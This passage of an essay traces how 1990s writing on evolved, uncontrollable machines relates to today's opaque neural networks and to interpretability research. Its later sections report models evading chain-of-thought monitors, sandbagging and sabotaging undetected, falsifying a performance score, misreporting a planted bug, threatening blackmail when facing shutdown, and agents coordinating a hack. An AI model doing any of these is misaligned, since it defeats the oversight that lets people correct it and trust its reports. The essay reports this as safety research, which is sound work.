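Marc Andreessen co-founded one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, which invests heavily in AI. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) names Kelly in a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he urges people to read. The list also includes Brand, Kurzweil, *Wired* co-founder Louis Rossetto, Andy Warhol, and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. It shows that Andreessen admires Kelly, but not which of Kelly's ideas he adopted.

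Andreessen never quotes Kelly in the manifesto itself. The passages closest to the 1990s writing are about economics. He calls the market an "exploratory, evolutionary, adaptive system", as Rothschild might have, and counts the precautionary principle among his enemies. He thinks any slowing of AI will lead to deaths.

He contradicts Kelly on control, writing that people "will always be the masters of technology". He admits that machines take some choices away from people by deciding for them, but thinks the freedom that comes with wealth outweighs this loss. He does not discuss whether anyone can explain how an AI system works.

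The manifesto owes more to Nick Land, a British philosopher with a small avant-garde following who also imagined a loss of control in the 1990s. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. Land pictured technology and markets fusing into a process that would leave humanity behind, but Andreessen suggests that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

This is fair evidence that 1990s writing contributed to a politics that opposes limits on AI. That politics can make it easier for companies to release systems nobody understands, but a reader could agree with all of the manifesto and still want engineers to explain what they build.

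### Similar words from other sources

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, came much closer to Hillis's argument. In *Software 2.0* (2017) he described training a network as a new way of programming, in which the engineer states a goal, such as winning at the board game Go, and the computer searches for a program that meets it. Hillis had described breeding programs in much the same way.

Karpathy did not cite Hillis or Kelly, and he did not need to have read them, because anyone who trains a network works this way. His case for accepting an opaque program was also more practical than theirs. He thought engineers would often have to choose between a program they understood that was 90 percent accurate and one they did not understand that was 99 percent accurate. He also listed disadvantages, including that a network can fail silently by picking up biases from its data.

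In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, Lee (2018) told computer scientists that they have less control over their designs than they probably realise. Programmers build new software by combining and altering existing pieces, and people keep copying whatever proves useful. Lee therefore thought a programmer's work was partly design and partly husbandry. He made an exception for some safety-critical software, such as programs that control lifts and aircraft.

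Much of this could have come from *Out of Control*, but Lee cites Richard Dawkins, Daniel Dennett and George Dyson. Dyson wrote one of the 1990s books about machines and evolution, so there may be an indirect connection, though the only work of his that Lee cites is a later history of early computing.

The word "emergent" shows how such a resemblance can arise. Jason Wei and colleagues popularised it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as a name for skills that large models have and smaller ones lack. They traced the idea to a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson, who was also prominent in the early years of the Santa Fe Institute. Waldrop and Kelly wrote about the institute's researchers, so the popular writers and the AI researchers could have got the word from the same scientists rather than from each other.

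The remark that AI systems are "grown, not built", in its various forms, is the wording most like that of the 1990s. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compared training one to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. He credited the remark to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research. The comparison to bacteria may also reflect Amodei's own training, since he has a doctorate in biophysics.

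He used the comparison as a warning. He wrote that it was basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and wanted researchers to catch up before the systems became much stronger. He also called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, though he probably didn't have Weizenbaum's book or Hillis's sorting programs in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, called a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". They argue that engineers understand the training process but not the mind it produces, and so cannot ensure that it wants what they intended. As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, whose members discussed Rothschild and Lanier. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he rejected one of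 the enthusiasts' favourite ideas, complaining that calling intelligence emergent tells nobody anything about how it works.

Comparing technology to things that grow can reassure people or alarm them, depending on what else the writer says. The spread of the comparison is therefore poor evidence that people have become more willing to accept opaque systems.

### The enthusiasts' low opinion of neural networks

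The 1990s enthusiasts were mostly recommending techniques other than neural networks. In chapter 15 of *Out of Control*, Kelly put his hopes in artificial evolution and had a low opinion of neural networks. A reader who took his technical advice in 1994 would have worked on genetic algorithms or artificial life. In 2026 he conceded that neural networks had worked "much better than anyone predicted".

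Kelly's enthusiasm for neural networks followed their success. In his 2014 *Wired* article *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*, he attributed their revival to cheap parallel chips, large collections of data and better algorithms, none of which depended on anyone's attitude to control.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that 1990s writing about evolved programs made opaque neural networks easier to accept, although someone used to unexplained evolved programs might find an unexplained network less shocking. For more than a decade after Kelly's book came out, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, partly because those methods had a clearer mathematical theory. They became much more tolerant of networks after 2012, when networks started to outperform other methods.

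### Prediction, connectionism and results

Statisticians had an argument for accepting black boxes that did not rely on comparisons with beehives. Leo Breiman of Berkeley set it out in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He described nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's symptoms, into outputs, such as whether the patient survives. He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians assume a fairly simple formula for what happens inside the box, fit it to the data and draw conclusions from it. The rest treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any program that predicts the outputs well for cases it has not seen.

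Breiman sided with the minority, largely because of his years as a consultant. One of his projects, an attempt to forecast smog in Los Angeles with traditional formulas, had failed. He thought the most accurate methods were usually hard to interpret. He invented the random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, and gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

Breiman still wanted people to understand nature, and he thought they would learn more about it from an accurate black box than from a neat formula that was wrong. David Cox, one of several statisticians who replied in the same journal, pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used fewer X-rays. Accuracy on past cases is not enough for such predictions, and Hillis's case for evolved flight software has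 the same weakness.

Neural network researchers had their own tradition, connectionism. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues argued that a mind's knowledge lies in the strengths of many connections, with no central controller or written rules. One of their networks learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples. At one stage it wrongly added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as young children do, although nobody had given it a rule about "-ed". Their work thus offered an example of a machine with uncontrolled parts and unscripted behaviour eight years before Kelly's book.

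Connectionists also argued about opacity among themselves and with their critics. The psychologist Michael McCloskey wrote in 1991 that a network that imitates human behaviour is not yet a theory of it, and compared networks to laboratory animals, which researchers still have to study. Other researchers developed methods for turning trained networks into readable rules, and by 1995 there were enough of these for a survey to compare. The people who later built the large networks came from a field that knew about the problem, and they continued because networks could do things nobody knew how to program.

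Defenders of opaque AI also use other examples. In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi told a large conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied that useful inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. LeCun was defending the use of systems that nobody had explained yet, whereas Kelly had treated the lack of an explanation as permanent.

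Success in practice may be enough to explain most of the change. In 2012 researchers entered programs in a contest to identify the main object in each of 100,000 photographs, with five guesses per picture. The network built by Hinton and his two students failed on 15.3 percent of the pictures, and the best rival entry failed on 26.2 percent. This result led Google and Baidu to bid for Hinton's firm. Within about two years nearly all the leading entrants were using networks, although the networks were no easier to explain than before.

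Accuracy is a weaker reason for accepting opacity in decisions about loans, jobs or prison, where people are entitled to an explanation. The 1990s writing could have softened demands for explanations by encouraging a general feeling that complex machines are beyond understanding, but many people went on demanding them. Since 2018 European law has entitled people to meaningful information about the logic behind some automated decisions that affect them, and at about the same time the American defence department started a research programme on explainable AI.

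### Evidence that would settle it

Most of the records that could answer the question are ordinary ones, and historians could start with the following.

| Record | Would support influence | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and mailing lists of neural-network researchers, 1994 to 2012 | They cite Kelly, Hillis or Levy when they defend a system they cannot explain | They defend it only by its accuracy, or by comparison with the brain |
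| Memos from companies and public bodies that bought such systems | Someone drops a request for an explanation because complex systems are supposed to be beyond understanding | They discuss only price, accuracy and law |
| Yearly sales of *Out of Control* in each country | Sales rise before local companies take up networks | Sales rise afterwards |
| Dated talks and posts by Zhang and other Chinese founders | They apply the book to software that learns | They apply it only to teams and platforms |

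The research papers would be the easiest to check. The main conference on neural networks has put its proceedings since 1987 online, so one person could search them for these names in a few days. Interviews would be quicker, and Olah could say where he got his remark about growing. But memories are less reliable than papers, because people who work in AI now have had years to connect the field with books they read long ago.

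Psychologists could give one group a passage from *Out of Control* and another group a neutral passage of the same length, then ask both whether a hospital should use an accurate program that nobody can explain. If about half of the second group said yes, the researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The experiment would show whether Kelly's prose can change minds today, but not how many minds it changed in 1994.

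A survey of people who subscribed to *Wired* in the 1990s would have a different problem. They probably already liked technology, so they might be more tolerant of opaque machines than their neighbours even if they had never read Kelly. Researchers would need answers from the same people before and after they subscribed, and those exist only if the magazine's market researchers happened to ask at the time.

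## How far today's neural networks fit the 1990s description

In the 1990s, Kelly, Hillis and Kauffman made claims about evolved programs that are specific enough to test on neural networks. They said that people breed such programs instead of designing them, that nobody can understand them, that nobody can be sure they contain nothing unwanted, and that they may be more reliable than programs software engineers write.

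### Bred or calculated

The claim about breeding is at least half right, because nobody designs the weights of a language model one by one. But breeding keeps the random variants that score well, while ordinary training uses gradient descent, which calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error.

Testing variants can give the same slope as calculation, as the single connection from the first section shows. Its weight was 0.5, its input 2 and the wanted output 3, and calculation showed the squared error falling at a rate of 8 per unit of added weight. Trying weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead gives errors of 4.84 and 3.24, a difference of 1.6 over a gap of 0.2, which is again 8 per unit. Two trials are enough for one weight, but in a network with billions of weights, a random variant changes all of them at once and gets only one score, so a breeder cannot tell which changes helped. Averaging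 over many variants shows which changes helped, but gradient descent gets the slope for every weight from one backward pass through the network.

Evolution strategies work by this kind of trial. In each round, the program makes copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights and scores each one. It then moves the original network in the direction of the noise that scored well. Many researchers assumed that this would fail on large networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made it work on language models with billions of weights, using only 30 copies per round. Their models had to reach a target number by combining given numbers, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion weights went from 10 percent correct to 60.5 percent. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for further training, reached 32.5 percent at best. On another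 model, the lead was much smaller, 16.8 percent to 14.5 percent. All these models had already learned language through gradient descent.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used evolution to train a small language model from scratch, with more than a million variants per round. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by gradient descent (fewer bits mean better prediction). The two networks had different designs, so the comparison shows only that evolution can work, not that it is the better method. The researchers also proved that, if the noise is small enough, the evolutionary update gets closer to the calculated slope as the number of weights grows. In very large networks, evolution is therefore largely an indirect way of estimating what gradient descent calculates directly.

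Some theorists think gradient descent is a kind of selection. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes a law, derived by Frank, that gives natural selection and gradient descent the same mathematical form. In both, the change is a push towards improvement, scaled by how readily each trait can move, plus a bias and some noise. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) accepts gradient descent as selection even though the gradient biases the variation, and compares it with the breeding of domestic animals. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes training as a single round of selection, which strengthens useful patterns among the random starting weights but cannot produce new variation afterwards. Kelly's word "bred" therefore fits today's neural networks if it is used loosely.

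The difference between gradient descent and evolution matters more to someone who wants to steer the result. With gradient descent, trainers can take one wrong answer, supply the right one and adjust every weight to make the right one more likely. A breeder learns only that one variant did better than another. But gradient descent needs a goal whose slope somebody can calculate, while evolution needs only a score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies because its goal was a relationship between two separate outputs, a model's answer and its statement about whether it knew the answer.

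Gradient descent gives trainers more control during training than artificial evolution does, but with either method they still have to study the finished network to learn what its weights do.

### What researchers can explain

The units of a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a partial stand-in for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few texts and often matches something people recognise, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features affected which, then suppressed or added features in the real model to see whether its output changed as they expected from the graph.

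Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed that it reached this answer partly in two steps, rather than only recalling a memorised answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

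Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out that the last digit is 5, and the two combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to how it works.

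In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a second technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the internal pattern that, on average over a thousand sample texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They called the set of these patterns the J-space. By checking which patterns are active, researchers get a list of words that the model may never write. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears on the list, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

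| What the researchers changed inside the model | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced "Texas" with "California" in the question about Dallas | Austin | Sacramento |
| Suppressed "rabbit" before the second line of a rhyme | A line ending in "rabbit" | A line ending in "habit" |
| Replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs | 8 | 6 |
| Replaced "France" with "China" in a question about the capital | Paris | Beijing |

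The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). When the researchers deleted its most active contents, the model still wrote fluently and could find facts in a passage, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest.

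The J-space emerged during training, and nobody at Anthropic designed it. Kelly thought that nobody could know what triggers an event in such a system. The researchers found some of the triggers the way biologists studied bee swarms, by changing one part and checking the effect on the whole.

Researchers are still far from explaining a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Analyzing a prompt of even a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Their most consistent finding was the model's complexity, and they concluded that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe its mechanisms faithfully. Hillis had a similar problem on a tiny scale with his sorting network.

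The J-space may also miss ideas that have no one-word name, because its patterns mostly stand for single words. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and they do not know what puts a concept into the J-space. Anthropic was studying its own products, although Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

### Reading what Astra writes

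An easier way to follow a model's reasoning is to read its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Developers can monitor this text for signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the method had become less useful. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating content. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and sometimes it could also commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that the evidence came mostly from tests where people had told the model to hide things, and that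 it had found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote down less that would raise a flag. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

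Contrary to Kelly, people's understanding of neural networks can grow or shrink. In the summer of 2026, researchers got better at looking inside models while a leading model's written reasoning became less informative.

### Keeping out what nobody wants

In Kelly's account, Kauffman's answer to the student holds because breeders cannot list everything they don't want. Developers now try to avoid needing such a list by training models on general principles.

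*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment of this kind on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers stopped the model partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question, such as what the most honest next step would be. The model wrote a reflection with some of Anthropic's written principles in its context. The researchers then trained the model to produce the reflections without the principles. They did not train it on how to do the tasks.

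Afterwards, they tested the model on 27 records of an agent that had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one. The model had to take over and write a progress report, which another language model graded from 0, for admitting the bug was fake, to 1, for presenting it as real. Training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. On a separate test of 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, the average fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Deleting J-space patterns for words related to ethics and reflection raised the first average back to 0.22 but reversed only part of the second improvement.

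This is a good reply to Kauffman's answer because the model behaved better in situations it had not been shown how to handle. But the training tasks included similar misconduct, such as an agent changing code to suppress a failing test. The researchers do not know how far the effect extends, and neither score reached zero.

In another experiment, Lindsey's team examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to please a flawed scoring program. After a list of law schools, it told users in 42 percent of its answers to call 911 if they saw a crime, and in 56 percent it urged them to vote. The researchers found the features connected with the scoring program's flaws and suppressed them, and the two figures fell to 6 percent and zero. They could change the finished model, whereas a breeder in Kelly's book had to return to the scoring rule and breed again. But the researchers already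 knew that the model had been trained to have a hidden goal, and what that goal was.

Kauffman still looks most right about reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole in its scoring. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that held the score, and the J-space pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false figures. Reading the J-space exposed this case, but the researchers do not claim that it would expose every one. A habit that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space.

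The training method may matter too. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the scoring unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies did not. They explain that evolution strategies reward many slightly different networks together, so a trick that works only for one exact set of weights adds little to the score. That is plausible, but a trick that works for all of those networks would still spread. Sarkar's team showed that this kind of evolution behaves more like gradient descent as the random changes to the weights get smaller, so the protection may depend on the size of those changes.

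The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder. It wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst investigated to find out which training conditions led to them. This proposal fits part of Kauffman's point, because the log would record harms after they happen, but it also assumes that people can discover and correct their causes.

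### More reliable than engineered software?

Hillis would have trusted evolved flight software over his own, but whether a trained network is more reliable than a handwritten program depends on the job. Engineers can prove that an adding circuit is correct for every pair of numbers it accepts, but nobody has such a proof for the two paths by which Claude adds 36 and 59. A developer who needs correct sums can let the model use a calculator. But handwritten programs were always much worse at conversation and recognising photographs, so a trained network can make many mistakes at these jobs and still be more reliable.

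Some of those mistakes now have explanations. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that makes it say it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions somebody well known, such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names switch the circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the same features may still switch the circuit off, and the model makes something up. The researchers caused this error deliberately by activating the features for known answers, which made the model say that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess. Finding the cause of an error is the first step towards repairing a network, as it is with a handwritten program.

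Hillis relied on rigorous testing, but a language model, unlike his sorting networks, can behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario as an e-mail assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never resorted to blackmail, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the result makes good behavior in tests less reassuring.

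Tests can also miss rare faults, as they could with Hillis's flight software. Even if Astra had received no flags in 54,000 tasks, it could have had a fault that occurs once in 20,000 tasks. If people gave it ten million tasks a day, that fault would appear 500 times daily.

Besides testing Astra, OpenAI isolated it more strictly inside the company, encrypted saved versions of it, and monitored every use of the model with outside tools. This resembles the advice in the 1999 analysis of Thompson's chip to put a simple, checkable system around a complicated one, although the monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is usually a language model too. OpenAI also reported that Astra resists hostile instructions much better than Sol. Such comparisons show that learned systems are improving, but not that Hillis's aeroplane would be safer than one running conventional software.

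### A law or a price

The best evidence for Kelly's trade-off is that the most capable systems are also the least understood, and that some recent gains have come with reasoning that is even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design, which passes intermediate results through the same layers several times before the model produces a word, so more of the work can happen without appearing in the text. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor.

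Any full account of a model that can answer questions about thousands of cities, diseases and programming languages will be enormous, because the model must store so much. No training method will change that. This is the basis of a deeper argument that capability brings opacity, but an encyclopaedia is also enormous, and readers can use it easily because they can look up the entry they need. Capability would necessarily bring opacity only if nobody could build a capable network in which people can find the relevant part.

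Some researchers have tried to build such networks. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as choosing which quotation mark closes a piece of text in a program, they could isolate a small circuit and describe what its parts do. At a given size, the sparser networks were easier to read but less capable, as Kelly would have predicted, but larger networks offered a better combination of readability and capability. The researchers had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the largest language models have many billions.

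The J-space is a second reason to doubt that the trade-off always holds. Multi-step reasoning is among the most advanced things these models do, and in Anthropic's experiments it depended on the J-space, the part of the model that people can most easily read. The fluent, automatic processing outside the J-space was harder to interpret. If this pattern holds in more capable models, their reasoning need not be less readable.

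The trade-off therefore seems real with present methods. It may shrink as methods improve, though nobody has yet made a readable network that can compete with the leading models. It is also unclear whether companies will accept the trade-off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. He told Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that even if OpenAI goes no further with designs that hide a model's reasoning, "others might".
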